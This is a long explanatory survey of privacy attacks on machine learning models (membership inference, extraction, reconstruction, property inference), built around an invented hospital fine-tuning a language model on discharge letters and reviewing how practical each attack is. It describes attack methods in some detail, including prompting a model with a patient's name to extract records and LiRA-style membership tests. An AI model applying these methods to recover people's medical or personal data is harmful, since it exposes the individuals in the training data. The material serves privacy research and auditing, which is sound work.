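# Training-data leakage attacks on machine learning models: how practical the threat is, and how it compares with ordinary security failures

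## What is a training-data leakage attack, and how does it differ from a data breach?

A training-data leakage attack is any method of learning about a machine learning model's training data from the model, its answers, or the updates that pass between computers while it trains. A machine learning model is a computer program that gets its behaviour from examples rather than hand-written rules. A training procedure adjusts a large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, until the program does well on the examples. Those numbers depend on the training data and can carry traces of it, so someone who can query the model or inspect its parameters may be able to recover information about the data.

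Suppose a hospital takes a ready-made language model and trains it further on 20,000 of the hospital's discharge letters to draft new ones. It then sends the model to an outside hosting company, which runs it for the hospital's doctors. The letters stay on site, but the hospital wants to know how much of their content has left with the model.

### How a model comes to hold single records

A language model takes in text as small pieces, called tokens, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. In pre-training, developers run the model over a very large body of text and repeatedly adjust its parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. This reduces the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. The loss is 0.69 if the true next token had a probability of one half, and 4.6 if it had a probability of one in a hundred. Fine-tuning,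 which is what the hospital does with its letters, repeats the procedure on a smaller and often private set of data, starting from the pre-trained parameters.

A model lowers its loss mostly by learning patterns common to many letters, such as the usual order of the sections or the drugs that go with diabetes. But the loss also falls if the model gives a higher probability to one patient's phone number after that patient's name, and ordinary training rewards both in the same way. A model has overfitted if it does clearly better on its training examples than on fresh data from the same source. Overfitting is measured as an average over the whole data set, so a model can memorise specific examples even when the average shows little overfitting.

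In *TRAP*, Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on fictional job applications in which each applicant had a number that followed from six details in the file by an unstated rule. When the rule was easy, the models learned it within a few passes through the data and stored almost nothing about individuals. When it was too hard to find, they could lower the loss only by tying each number to its applicant's name, and they did so. Memorisation kept growing well after the loss on fresh text, the validation loss, reached its lowest point. Stopping training at that point removed much of the memorisation, but helped least with rare, unpredictable details inside otherwise ordinary text, which is mostly what a patient's private details are.

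The closest real parallel to the invented hospital comes from Yale. In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on 10,000 inpatient records and measured how often the output repeated 30 consecutive tokens of a training record. In the model they followed, that rate had risen substantially by the third or fourth pass through the data, and it reached 7.5% at the seventh pass and 11.6% at the tenth. Validation loss kept improving until the seventh pass, where a careful engineer would stop, so good practice against overfitting still leaves memorised records in the finished model. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly concludes, from experiments on more and less predictable languages, that some memorisation is unavoidable at the point of best learning.

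Models can also memorise text because it is repeated in the training data. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) found in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* that models retain both rare and duplicated sequences, but tend to forget the duplicated ones as they train on other text, so a duplicated sequence needs many copies to stay memorised. Medical records contain such copies because doctors paste text from one note into the next. Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) found in *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* that 37.5% of the memorised passages that were both revealing and unique to one patient recurred across several of that patient's notes.

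*The Secret Sharer* (2018), a paper by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, calls the harmful part of this "unintended memorisation", which means that a model retains training data that is irrelevant to its task and does not improve its accuracy. To measure it, they planted canaries in the training data and checked whether the trained model revealed them. Canaries are random secrets that the model could not have learned anywhere else.

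Without a canary, it is harder to tell memorisation from competence, because a correct guess about a patient is a leak only if the model would have guessed worse without that patient's record. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of tuberculosis. A medical model should suggest it for a 36-year-old with weight loss and a cough, but not for a 36-year-old with high blood pressure and knee pain merely because that patient's tuberculosis was in the training data. In the paper's tests, a model predicted HIV from a very low count of certain immune cells, which is a sound medical inference. It also predicted alcohol abuse, in 31% of its sampled continuations, for a 48-year-old whose prompt contained little beyond a history of falls. The researchers marked the second case for further checks.

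### Four families of attack

In membership inference, the attacker already has a record and tries to determine whether it was in the training data. Models tend to do better on examples they were trained on, and the simplest version of the attack relies only on this difference. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes this version in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. The attacker sets a threshold, such as the average loss on training examples, and counts any record with a lower loss as a member. For example, someone with a copy of a discharge letter could run it through the hospital's model and check whether the model predicts the wording unusually well.

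In an extraction attack, the attacker gets a generative model to reproduce training data in its output. For example, the attacker might type the opening of a discharge letter, with a real name and date of birth, and let the model continue. NIST cites researchers who gave language models a single sentence from a *New York Times* article and recovered further fragments piece by piece from the models' continuations. Success varies greatly with the model and the prompt. Model extraction is a different attack, in which the attacker steals the model's parameters through queries.

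Reconstruction calculates training examples from a model's parameters or from training updates. Suppose the hospital had trained its model jointly with five others, each sending a coordinator numerical updates instead of letters. The coordinator could then search for a text that would have produced the update it received. *Securing AI Systems* (2025) makes the same distinction between extraction, which draws out memorised text through repeated queries, and reconstruction, which derives data points from a model's internal representations. Some writers use "reconstruction" more loosely, to include attacks that recover only a typical member of a class, such as an average-looking face, which may match no real training photograph.

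In property inference, the attacker tries to learn a fact about the data set as a whole. Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?*, fine-tuned models on 6,500 conversations between patients and doctors, with the share of female patients set at 30, 50 or 70%. In their simplest attack, they opened a conversation with a line like "Hi, doctor, I have a medical question", collected thousands of continuations, had another model label the patient's sex in each, and used the share of women as their estimate. For the Llama 3 model, fine-tuned on whole conversations, the estimate was off by an average of 0.6 to 1.3 percentage points. When they fine-tuned it only on the doctors' replies, the error grew to between 6 and 24 points, because a patient's sex shows mainly in the patient's own words. The hospital trains on whole letters, which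 is the more exposed case.

Learning a property of a whole data set can embarrass an institution, but it seldom exposes anyone in particular. A hospital may not want others to know how many of its patients have HIV, and *Secure Confidential Business Information When Sharing Machine Learning Models* (2025) treats such properties as possible trade secrets. Domingo-Ferrer (2025) points out in *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* that knowing 60% of the patients are women reveals almost nothing about a given patient. He allows one exception, joint training in which a participant's data come from one person or a few. If a phone trains on its owner's health measurements, for example, a property of that data set is a property of the owner. A property also reveals something about each individual when nearly everyone in the data set shares it.

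Differential privacy, the standard protection for individuals, is a training method that mathematically limits how much any one record can affect the model. It is of little use against property inference because no single record has much effect on the proportion being inferred, and several papers that NIST cites report negative results. In *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks*, Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2026) instead train the finished model a little more, so that its output shifts towards a proportion the owner has chosen.

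### What an attack can disclose about a person

Statisticians who publish surveys and censuses have long distinguished two kinds of disclosure, and Domingo-Ferrer applies the distinction to models. Identity disclosure links an unnamed piece of data to the person it describes. Attribute disclosure gives the attacker a confidential fact, such as a diagnosis, about a known person. Either can happen without the other. For example, if an attacker narrows the search for her neighbour's letter to three candidates, and all three record the same cancer, she learns his diagnosis without knowing which letter is his.

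Membership disclosure, a later addition from machine learning, occurs when an attacker learns that a person's record was in the training data. It seems weaker than the other kinds of disclosure, but how much it reveals depends on what the people in the data have in common. At the invented hospital, it would reveal that the person was once an inpatient, which relatives and colleagues probably know already. If the hospital had fine-tuned the model only on letters from its HIV clinic, everyone in the training data would have HIV, so an attacker who proved that a person's record was there would also prove that the person was infected. This would be true even if the hospital had deleted every mention of the disease before training. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) gave the same warning about models that set the dose of a medicine for a particular disease in *Membership Inference Attacks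 Against Machine Learning Models*, the paper that brought membership inference to machine learning.

Domingo-Ferrer doubts that such findings are often conclusive. In his example, Alice knows a few things about her neighbour Neil, such as his age, job and postcode. If she finds a matching record in the training data, it may belong to another man with the same details, so Neil can plausibly deny that it is his unless the data cover the whole population. The argument is strong against an attacker who has only a few such details. It is weaker against one who holds a full letter, since a full letter fits only one patient, but that attacker already has most of the contents and can learn only what the copy leaves out. The attacker can try to find the missing item by submitting the record once with "HIV", once with "cancer" and so on, and seeing which version looks most like a member of the training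 data. Each guess needs its own membership test, and each test can be wrong.

### Inferences and copies

In a data breach, someone gets unauthorised access to the data themselves. A thief who copies the hospital's folder of letters has the exact text of all 20,000, with the names attached. An attacker who has only the model must use it to infer or reconstruct what was in the letters. The result may be a person whose letter was probably in the training data, a plausible diagnosis, or a paragraph that may or may not come from a real letter. A breach can also lead to a leakage attack. If someone steals the model's parameters from the hosting company, the theft is a breach, and using those parameters to work out information about patients is a leakage attack.

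Unlike a data breach, a leakage attack gives an outsider no original records against which to check the results. Li and colleagues counted 3,192 pieces of protected health information, mostly dates and ages but also 901 names, in 10,000 outputs of a fine-tuned model, but they had the original records and checked every item against them. Domingo-Ferrer regards the lack of originals as the main weakness of reconstruction, because even a convincing result does not prove that the information was in the training data. NIST adds that models may attach private details to the wrong person. Text that a model did memorise can also reveal little about a patient. In tests by Ronaghi and colleagues, 36% of the memorised tokens were template text, such as standard lists of symptoms the patient did not have. An attacker who draws a false conclusion about someone and acts on it can still harm that person.

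An attack's results are uncertain, so describing its accuracy takes two figures, the true positive rate and the false positive rate. Suppose an attacker tests 100 people, 20 of whom had a letter in the training data. The attack flags 12 of those 20, a true positive rate of 60%, and 8 of the other 80, a false positive rate of 10%, so 12 of its 20 flags are correct. Now suppose the attacker tests 1,000 people, again including 20 who had a letter in the training data. At the same rates, the attack flags 12 of those 20 and 98 of the other 980, so only about one flag in nine is correct. The proportion is lower because the base rate, the share of people tested who had a letter in the training data, fell from 20% to 2%.

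### Threat models and the risk that remains

How much the hospital should worry depends on the attacker. A threat model describes who the attacker is, what they can see and do, and what they want. Ronaghi and colleagues showed how much the attacker's knowledge of a patient matters by training a model on 378,000 notes from American family doctors, then prompting it for sensitive diagnoses. They scored the results on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. With facts an acquaintance might have, such as age, occupation and number of children, the average was 0.53. With a name, date of birth, last visit date, doctor and practice, it rose to 0.74, and to 0.91 for abortion. For similar patients whose notes were not in the training data, the average was about 0.22 lower, close to guesswork again, so the gain came from memorisation. The set-up favoured the attacker because the notes kept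 their identifying details and every patient had at least one sensitive diagnosis.

Everything in that second list appears on an ordinary appointment reminder. Operational security is meant to keep such details from unauthorized people. It is the everyday protection of data and systems through access control, credentials, logging, supplier checks and staff practice. The same measures protect both the hospital's letter folder and the hosting company's copy of the model.

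Residual risk is the risk that remains after protective measures are in place. The hospital might use software to strip names and dates from its letters, stop training when the validation loss is lowest, and let only its own doctors query the model. But the software can miss sensitive details. When Li and colleagues read 200 outputs that overlapped with their source records, they found 30 identifying details that an automatic detector had missed, most of them the patient's sex. They also found 98 sensitive items outside the usual definition of an identifier, including histories of substance abuse and a death in the family. A hospital that relied on such a tool would be fine-tuning on details like these, and would have to decide whether it could accept that before sending the model to the hosting company.

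## What can an attacker do, depending on who holds the model's parameters?

The hospital's doctors can query its model, but they see only the letters it drafts, not its parameters. Researchers usually call this black-box access. The hosting company has white-box access, which means it holds the parameters and can compute anything that follows from them.

The terms "black-box" and "white-box" each cover different situations. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) review attacks that exploit explanations of a model's decisions. In *SoK*, they object that papers use "black-box" both for a service that returns only a label and for one that also returns a gradient, which shows how the output would change with a small change in each part of the input. They cite an experiment in which researchers copied a network that reads handwritten digits to 95% accuracy with 10 gradient queries, but needed 1,000 queries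 when they got only labels. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) also finds the terms inconsistent, and separates attackers who see the parameters throughout training from those who see only the final ones. It is more useful to ask what each party can observe, who can limit or record its attempts, and whether the owner can still take the model back.

### The positions one by one

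A user of a commercial language model normally gets little more than text. *Have You Ever Seen Them?* (2026) says that access to parameters is rarely realistic for such services, and that many do not return probabilities either. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026) reports that services that do return them usually cover at most the 20 most likely tokens at each position. If the next token of a real discharge letter is not among those 20, the user learns only that its probability was no higher than the twentieth token's. *Hey, That's My Data!* (2025) describes how a provider trying to hide what it trained on could reveal even less by withholding probabilities, randomising answers and restricting customers' fine-tuning.

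Someone who holds the parameters can run any text through the model and read off the exact probability of every token. If the model was fine-tuned, they can often compare these probabilities with those from the starting model, because it is public. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) ran thirteen existing attacks that needed only the loss on each token from the target, and some of them compared it with the loss under a pre-trained model. Suppose a letter has an average loss of 2.1 per token under the public model and 1.3 under the hospital's fine-tuned model. Part of that drop comes from patterns that all of the hospital's letters share, so the attacker has to compare it with the drop for letters the model cannot have seen, such as those written after training.

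| Position | What it can observe | Limits, filters and logs | Can the owner still patch or withdraw the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| User who sees only answers | Generated text | The operator can limit, filter and log every query | Yes, for all users at once |
| User who also sees probabilities | Text, plus probabilities for some of the likeliest tokens | As above | Yes, and the operator can switch the probabilities off |
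| Downloader or thief with the parameters | Exact loss on any text, internal values, gradients | None | No. A new version leaves the old copies as they were |
| Host | The same, plus the users' requests | Only those the host sets for its own staff | Partly. The owner can replace the model, but must trust the host to delete the old one |
| Fine-tuning company that receives the data | The training data, every intermediate version, the finished model | Only those the company sets for its own staff | Withdrawing the model does not bring back the data |
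| Supplier of the starting model | The starting parameters, which it could prepare so that they leak more later. It sees the finished model only if it gains access in another way | Depends on that access | The owner can change supplier, but must repeat the fine-tuning |
| Participant in joint training | The shared model as it develops and, in some arrangements, other participants' updates | The joint procedure limits what it receives, but not what it does with it | The group can replace the final model, but cannot recall updates already sent |

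The table shows what an operator can do, but a log is of little use if nobody reads it, and a hospital may not know whether its host keeps one. In joint training, keeping the intermediate updates secret can also protect less than expected. *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model* (2024) studied training with differential privacy and found that this secrecy added no protection against an attacker who could insert a specially crafted update at every step.

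The hospital's doctors belong in the first row. So does a criminal who steals a doctor's password, although that password probably opens the patient records too, which would leave no reason to attack the model. A patient's employer or former spouse is not in the table unless they get a login or the hospital opens the model to the public. An engineer at the hosting company is in the host's row, and an intruder who copies the model from the company's servers is in the thief's row. If the hospital published its model for other hospitals to use, everyone with an internet connection would be in the downloader's row. The firm that supplied the ready-made language model has never seen the letters, so it would need some access to the fine-tuned version. If the hospital had trained the model jointly with five others, each of those five would be a participant.

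### The argument that the loss is enough

The hospital wants to know how much better an attacker does in the thief's or host's row than in the rows above. *White-box vs Black-box* (Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues, 2019) gives the best-known argument that parameters add nothing to a membership test. Training involves chance, for example in the order of the examples, so the same letters could have produced many different sets of parameters. The argument assumes that the probability of getting any particular set falls exponentially as its total loss on the training examples rises. A number called the temperature, T, sets how random the outcome is.

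Suppose for now that the attacker is testing whether one letter was in the training data and knows which other letters were. The attacker wants to know how much more likely the model's parameters are if training included the letter than if it did not. The other letters contribute the same factor to both probabilities, so they cancel in the ratio. The ratio then depends only on the letter's loss under the hospital's model and its typical loss under models trained without it.

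log-odds of membership = (typical loss − observed loss) / T + ln(λ / (1 − λ))

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the probability that the letter is a member divided by the probability that it is not, and λ is the base rate. If T is 1 and the letter's loss is 2 below the typical figure, a base rate of 20% gives a 65% probability of membership, while a base rate of 2% gives only 13%. A real attacker does not know the other letters, so the full formula averages over what they could be, but it still depends on the target's parameters only through the loss.

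To use the formula, the attacker must estimate the typical loss, usually by training comparison models, called shadow or reference models, some with the letter and some without. LiRA, the likelihood ratio attack that Carlini and colleagues introduced in 2022, checks which group the target model's result resembles more. It has become the standard baseline for new tests.

Even if the assumption holds, parameters can help an attacker who lacks a good estimate of the typical loss. Sablayrolles and colleagues tested this on a simple model that tells trucks from boats. With 400 images, half of them members, a test that used the parameters was right 57.0% of the time, compared with 54.4% for a single loss threshold applied to every image. With 6,000 images, the figures were 51.8% and 51.0%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. The parameter test does not carry over to neural networks, because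 two networks that behave alike can have very different parameters.

### The reply from ordinary training

Suri, Zhang and Evans (2024), in *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?*, reject the exponential assumption. Developers usually train neural networks by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the parameters after each small random batch of examples. To get the distribution that Sablayrolles and colleagues assume, a developer would have to shrink the adjustments towards zero and add carefully designed random noise, neither of which is part of ordinary training. Suri and colleagues show that the parameters ordinary training produces depend on both the training loss and its curvature, which is how sharply the loss rises as the parameters move away from the point where training settles.

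The best membership score therefore contains further terms, two of which matter most. One measures how far the parameters would move if the letter had more weight in training. The other measures whether the letter moves them in the same direction as the rest of the training data. Both terms require the letter's gradient and a table of curvatures called the Hessian, and an attacker needs the parameters to calculate these. Suri and colleagues built a test from these terms and called it the inverse Hessian attack.

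This proof assumes that the loss forms a simple bowl around the point where training settles, that training ran long enough to settle there, and that removing a single record leaves the bottom of the bowl and its curvature unchanged. Suri and colleagues expect the last condition to hold unless the record is very unlike the others. That exception matters for a hospital, where a patient with a rare disease may have the most to lose. Suri and colleagues also leave open how much worse the best possible test without parameters would perform than theirs.

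In the experiments, the new test had a large advantage over LiRA on shopping records but not on images. Against a small network trained on 80,000 shopping records, it caught 7.5% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%, while LiRA caught 1.0%. On the two image datasets, each test was slightly ahead on one.

The inverse Hessian attack also had an advantage that few attackers would have, because Suri and colleagues gave it every other record in the training data. This is the standard worst case in the theory of differential privacy. On a smaller version of the shopping data, the attack caught 19.1% of members when it had all the other records, 4.2% when it had nine-tenths of them and 1.6% when it had four-fifths. LiRA caught 2.8% without this knowledge. To see how much the parameters contributed, Suri and colleagues gave the same knowledge to a test based on loss alone. It scored 0.74,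 where 0.5 is guesswork, while the inverse Hessian attack scored 0.79. So the parameters probably did help, though LiRA scored 0.77 without the parameters or the other records.

The memory and computing time required are a further obstacle. The Hessian has a row and a column for every parameter, so for a language model with 7 billion parameters it would have 49 billion billion entries. Approximations avoid storing it, but they took 85 seconds per record even on the small shopping network. Suri and colleagues present the test as a tool for auditors and do not claim that it is a better attack.

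### Later comparisons

Bai, Pradhan and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Comparison of Membership Inference Attacks in Deep Transfer Learning*, compared the inverse Hessian attack with seven others on image models fine-tuned from public ones. This setup is closer to the hospital's situation than training from scratch. LiRA did best in most settings, but the inverse Hessian attack did clearly better on one set of medical images, PatchCamelyon, when there was plenty of fine-tuning data. Bai and colleagues link this result to the attack's use of all the other training records, so it is weak evidence about what an attacker could do with the parameters alone.

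*ImpMIA* (Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues, 2025) uses the parameters differently. In theory, the parameters of certain trained networks are approximately a weighted sum of the gradients of their training examples. The attacker collects a pool of candidates, calculates each one's gradient and looks for the weights that best rebuild the parameters. Candidates with large weights were probably in the training data. The method needs no reference models or knowledge of the training settings, but the pool has to contain all or a fair part of the training data.

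Golbari and colleagues compared the parameter test with LiRA on image classifiers at a false positive rate of 0.01%. When the attacker knew the training settings, the source of the data and the share of members in the pool, LiRA caught 7.6% of members and the parameter test caught 3.7%. LiRA still caught more members when the attacker lacked only one of these. When the attacker lacked all three, LiRA caught 2.3% and the parameter test caught 5.3%. Access to the parameters was therefore most useful to an attacker who knew little about how the owner had trained the model. A host may well know more than that if the owner sends the training settings along with the model.

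Such knowledge does not always help. Rahmani, Jafari Siavoshani and Rohban (2026) found in *Generalization and Membership Inference Attack a Practical Perspective* that an attacker who copied the owner's method of varying the training images could do up to five times better. But when the owner combined many such methods, copying them made the attack worse. The researchers also judge that LiRA can outperform every existing attack that uses parameters.

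For language models, the evidence is thinner and mixed. *AttenMIA* (Zaree, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's attention patterns, which show how much weight it gives each earlier token as it processes a text. On the WikiMIA benchmark, the test identified 87.9% of members (texts that were in the pre-training data) for a Llama 2 model, at a false positive rate of 1%. But WikiMIA takes its members and non-members from Wikipedia articles of different periods, so a trained classifier may partly be telling old articles from new ones. The paper also compares how well individual signals separate members from non-members on program code, using a scale from 0 for complete overlap to 1 for none. Attention scored 0.70 and the older methods scored between 0.51 and 0.56, but the 0.70 is the best result among many parts of the network, whereas each older method had a single score. *LUMIA* (2024)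 also reports gains from using a model's internal values. However, *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) describes a test that uses only generated text and does about as well as leading white-box attacks, or better.

Reviews also differ on how much access to a model's parameters helps an attacker. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) still relies on the 2019 result to call black-box attacks nearly as effective as white-box ones. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) says that attackers can make stronger inferences when they can see parameters, gradients or internal values.

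Suri and colleagues have the better theoretical case, since the 2019 proof does not cover the way people actually train networks. In practice, the extra gain from having the parameters looks modest for an attacker who does not already have much of the training data. Both the inverse Hessian attack and the test in *ImpMIA* work best for someone who has those data, usually the owner or an auditor.

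### Exact scores and unlimited attempts

In the 2019 argument, Sablayrolles and colleagues define black-box access so that the attacker knows the exact loss. The doctors see only text and don't know the loss, so the argument does not show that the hosting company learns no more than they do. The dispute is about whether the parameters add anything once an attacker has the loss, and many users of language models could get the loss only from the parameters.

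An attacker who holds the model's parameters can compute the exact probability of every token in a letter in one run. An attacker who sees only the model's answers has to estimate those probabilities by sampling. A token with a probability of one in a thousand appears about once in a thousand samples, so estimating its probability at a single position takes thousands of queries. Better sampling methods reduce this disadvantage. Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation*, tested GPT-5-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 4.5 Haiku using only their text output, and identified an average of 42% of training-set members at a false positive rate of 5%. At those rates, an attacker who tested 1,000 people, 20 of them members, would flag about 57 people, of whom about 8 would be members.

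An attacker who holds the parameters can run tests that nobody limits, filters or records. Compared with having full probabilities from a service, this freedom seems to be the main practical benefit, because the gain from seeing the model's internal values is uncertain. Compared with seeing only answers, the attacker also gains the exact loss, which improves the test itself. Suppose an attacker has the appointment details of all 20,000 patients and wants to score 500 possible diagnoses for each, which makes 10 million tests. Through a service that allows 60 queries a minute, this would take nearly four months, and anyone who reads the logs could see the queries. On a private copy that handles 100 a second, it would take little more than a day. The attacker could also turn off any filter that blocks patients' names, or dictate the first words of the answer.

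But more attempts do not make each attempt more reliable. Scoring the same letter on the same model a hundred times gives the same loss each time. Testing more candidates also produces more false alarms. At a false positive rate of 1%, the 499 wrong diagnoses for each patient would produce about five false flags, or some 100,000 across the hospital. Unlimited attempts help most when the attacker can recognise a success, as with a password that opens an account, and much less when the attacker is guessing a diagnosis they cannot check.

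An attacker who has a copy of the parameters can also keep using it after the owner fixes the model. Oksuz and colleagues note that once a company publishes a simplified model to explain a larger one, controls on queries no longer protect the simplified model. The same is true of a full set of parameters. If the hospital discovers that its model repeats phone numbers, it can replace the version its doctors use within hours, but a thief's copy will go on repeating them. If a patient asks the hospital to remove her letter and it retrains the model without her, the old copy still contains whatever the model memorised about her. The thief can also wait for new attacks to be developed, and these may still expose her medical history, which she cannot change as she could a stolen password.

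### Providers that already hold the data

A company that has the letters doesn't need a leakage attack. If the hospital had sent its 20,000 letters to an outside firm for fine-tuning, the firm could find out who was in the training data by opening the files. The hospital would need to ask who at the firm can open them, when the firm deletes them and whether it uses them for anything else, as it would with any supplier that handles patient records. If the firm deleted the letters but kept the model, it would have only the parameters and would then need a leakage attack to learn about the patients.

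Fine-tuning through an online service puts the provider in the same position, because the customer uploads the training examples. *AlienLM* (2026) proposes that the customer disguise the text with a secret one-to-one mapping and upload only the disguised version, so that the model learns to work in the disguised language. Through a commercial service, this takes some hours and costs a few hundred dollars. Experiments suggest that the provider cannot decipher the text, but this has not been proved. A fixed mapping also tends to preserve how often each item occurs, and analysing those frequencies is the traditional way to break such a code.

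The hosting company in the hospital's actual plan never receives the 20,000 letters, so it would have to attack the model to learn about them. But a doctor who wants a draft has to send notes about the patient to the model, and unless those notes are specially disguised, they reach the company's machines in readable form. If the hospital discharges 20,000 patients a year, a year of requests covers as many stays as the whole training set. A dishonest employee of the company who wanted medical information could read the notes without attacking the model.

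## Can outsiders tell whether a person's record was used in training?

An outsider who runs a membership test on a well-trained model will learn little about most people in its training data, but the test can give a nearly certain answer for a few people with unusual records. Researchers disagree about how much this matters, mainly because they disagree about how sure an attacker must be to cause harm.

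To run such a test on the hospital's model, the attacker must already have a discharge letter, perhaps from a stolen folder or a patient's own files.

### From one threshold to many comparison models

Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, tried the simplest test, which applies a single loss threshold to all records, on a network that sorts the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 collection into ten classes. Half of the photographs they tested were members, meaning they had been used in training, and the test was right about 60% of the time. But it could reliably identify only non-members. The 1% of photographs with the highest loss were all non-members, while only 48% of the 1% with the lowest loss, the strongest candidates for membership, were members.

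Using one loss threshold for every record fails because some records are easy for any model to predict. A letter about routine cataract surgery might have a loss of 1.1 whether or not the hospital trained on it, while a letter about a rare metabolic disease might have a loss of 1.9 if it was used in training and 2.4 if it wasn't. A threshold of 1.5 would identify the first letter as training data and the second as unused. If only the second was used, both answers are wrong.

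LiRA, from the same paper, compares each record only with itself. It works in four steps:

1. The attacker gathers similar records and trains many comparison models on random halves of them, so that about half of the models have seen the target letter.
2. The attacker runs the letter through every comparison model and notes the result. For a classifier, this is the probability p that the model gives to the right label, rescaled to ln(p / (1 − p)) so that the results roughly follow a bell curve. For a language model, it can simply be the loss.
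3. The attacker fits one bell curve to the results from models that saw the letter and another to the results from models that did not.
4. The attacker runs the letter through the target model and works out how much more likely its result is under the first curve than under the second. A ratio above a chosen threshold counts as a positive.

Suppose the letter's loss averages 1.6 in models trained on it and 1.9 in models that were not, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in both groups. Its loss in the hospital's model is 1.65, which is about 20 times as likely if the letter was in the training data as if it was not. An attacker who initially put the probability of membership at 50% should now put it at 95%, and one who started at 1% should now put it at 17%.

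With 256 comparison models and a false positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA identified 8.4% of the training records in CIFAR-10, where the single threshold identified none. It identified 27.6% in CIFAR-100, a harder collection with 100 classes, but only 1.4% for a small language model trained on Wikipedia text for 20 passes. Using more than 64 comparison models helped little. Another version needs less computation because it uses only models that have not seen the target record, so the attacker can train them before choosing a target. This version identifies at most a fifth fewer training records.

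Carlini and colleagues also changed how researchers score these attacks. They compared two hypothetical attacks, one that identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses about everyone else, and another that is right 50.05% of the time for any given person. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first is useful to an attacker. Most papers since have reported the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate.

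The Robust Membership Inference Attack (RMIA; Zarifzadeh et al., 2024) needs only one to four comparison models. *Information-Theoretic Membership Inference for Granular Quantification of Memorization* (Tao and Shokri, 2026) explains how it works. The attacker divides the letter's probability under the target model by its average probability under the comparison models, then calculates the same ratio for each letter in a pool of others. The letter beats another if its ratio is at least a set multiple of the other's, and its score is the share of the pool that it beats. If its ratio is four and the multiple is two, it beats every letter with a ratio of two or less. If 900 of the 1,000 letters in the pool have such ratios, the score is 0.9.

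RMIA needs a pool about a tenth the size of the training set. Tao and Shokri's InfoRMIA replaces RMIA's count with an average difference measured in bits, which gives a finer score from a much smaller pool, and it beat RMIA on tables, images and text. But *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, by Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues, reports that newer methods do not outperform LiRA when the attacker has more than about 128 comparison models.

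### What a positive result is worth

Precision is the share of flagged records that really are members. It depends on the true positive rate (TPR), the false positive rate (FPR) and the base rate p:

precision = p·TPR / (p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR)

Against a classifier of shopping records called Purchase-100, the LiRA attack had a true positive rate of 4.1% at a false positive rate of 0.1%. At those rates, if half of 100,000 candidate records are members (records used in training), the attack flags 2,050 members and 50 non-members, a precision of 97.6%. If one in ten is a member, it flags 410 members and 90 non-members, and precision falls to 82%. If one in a hundred is a member, it flags 41 members and 99 non-members, and precision is about 29%. In every case it misses 95.9% of the members.

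The base rate depends on the attacker's candidates and what the attacker already knows about them, and the attack cannot improve it. A man who knows that his former wife was in this hospital in the right year may start with a base rate near one half, while someone with a stolen file of letters from every hospital in the region starts with a much lower one.

For a given base rate, an attack's precision depends only on the ratio of its true positive rate to its false positive rate. To reach 95% precision, that ratio must be 19 when half the candidates are members, 171 when one in ten is, and about 1,900 when one in a hundred is. In the Purchase-100 result, the ratio is 41.

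### The argument that the threat is weak

In *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks*, Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer propose five conditions that an attack must meet all at once to count as a real threat. They apply these conditions to 13 influential attacks on classifiers. Researchers had tested most of the attacks on several data sets, for a total of 61 pairs of attack and data set.

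| Condition | What it requires | Result |
|---|---|---|
| C0: the data allow disclosure | The data cover a whole population, all records that match what the attacker knows share the same confidential value, and the attacker's knowledge is plausible | No data set covered its population |
| C1: the model is not overfitted | Accuracy on training data is at most 10 points above accuracy on new data | 27 of the 37 pairs with enough information failed |
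| C2: the model is competitive | Accuracy is within 5% of the best published result | 38 of the 50 pairs with enough information failed |
| C3: the attack is reliable | The false positive rate is near zero, and precision is at least 95% when one candidate in ten is a member | 16 of 61 pairs passed |
| C4: the attack is affordable | The attacker needs at most one additional model, a fairly simple decision rule and few queries | 8 of 13 attacks failed |

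No attack met C1 to C4 together. The two that came closest were both tested on handwritten digits. One needed 50 additional models, and the other needed little computation but was unreliable. Four of the 16 reliable pairs involved attacks that found only about one to three members. Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer conclude that membership inference is a weak threat to predictive models, and that giving up accuracy to defend against it is often a bad trade for model owners. They leave language models for later work.

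C0 builds on Domingo-Ferrer's point that people can deny a match unless the training data cover the whole population. If the data do cover everyone, he adds, a membership test is pointless because everyone already knows who is in the data. Statistical offices rely on this deniability when they publish only a sample of a survey. The smaller the sample, the less likely it is that a record unique in the sample is also unique in the population. A hospital could use the same approach by fine-tuning a model on a random selection of its letters.

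### Does deniability protect a patient?

That argument fails when a sensitive fact defines the data set, as at the HIV clinic. Nobody knows in advance who appears in the clinic's letters, yet appearing in them is enough to reveal the infection. The *Critical Review* accepts that membership of a mental health study or an addiction programme can be a breach of privacy, which is hard to reconcile with C0 as a necessary condition.

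LiRA requires the whole record, and a full letter matches only one patient, so deniability offers little protection against it. The only remaining doubt comes from LiRA's error rates, which C3 covers.

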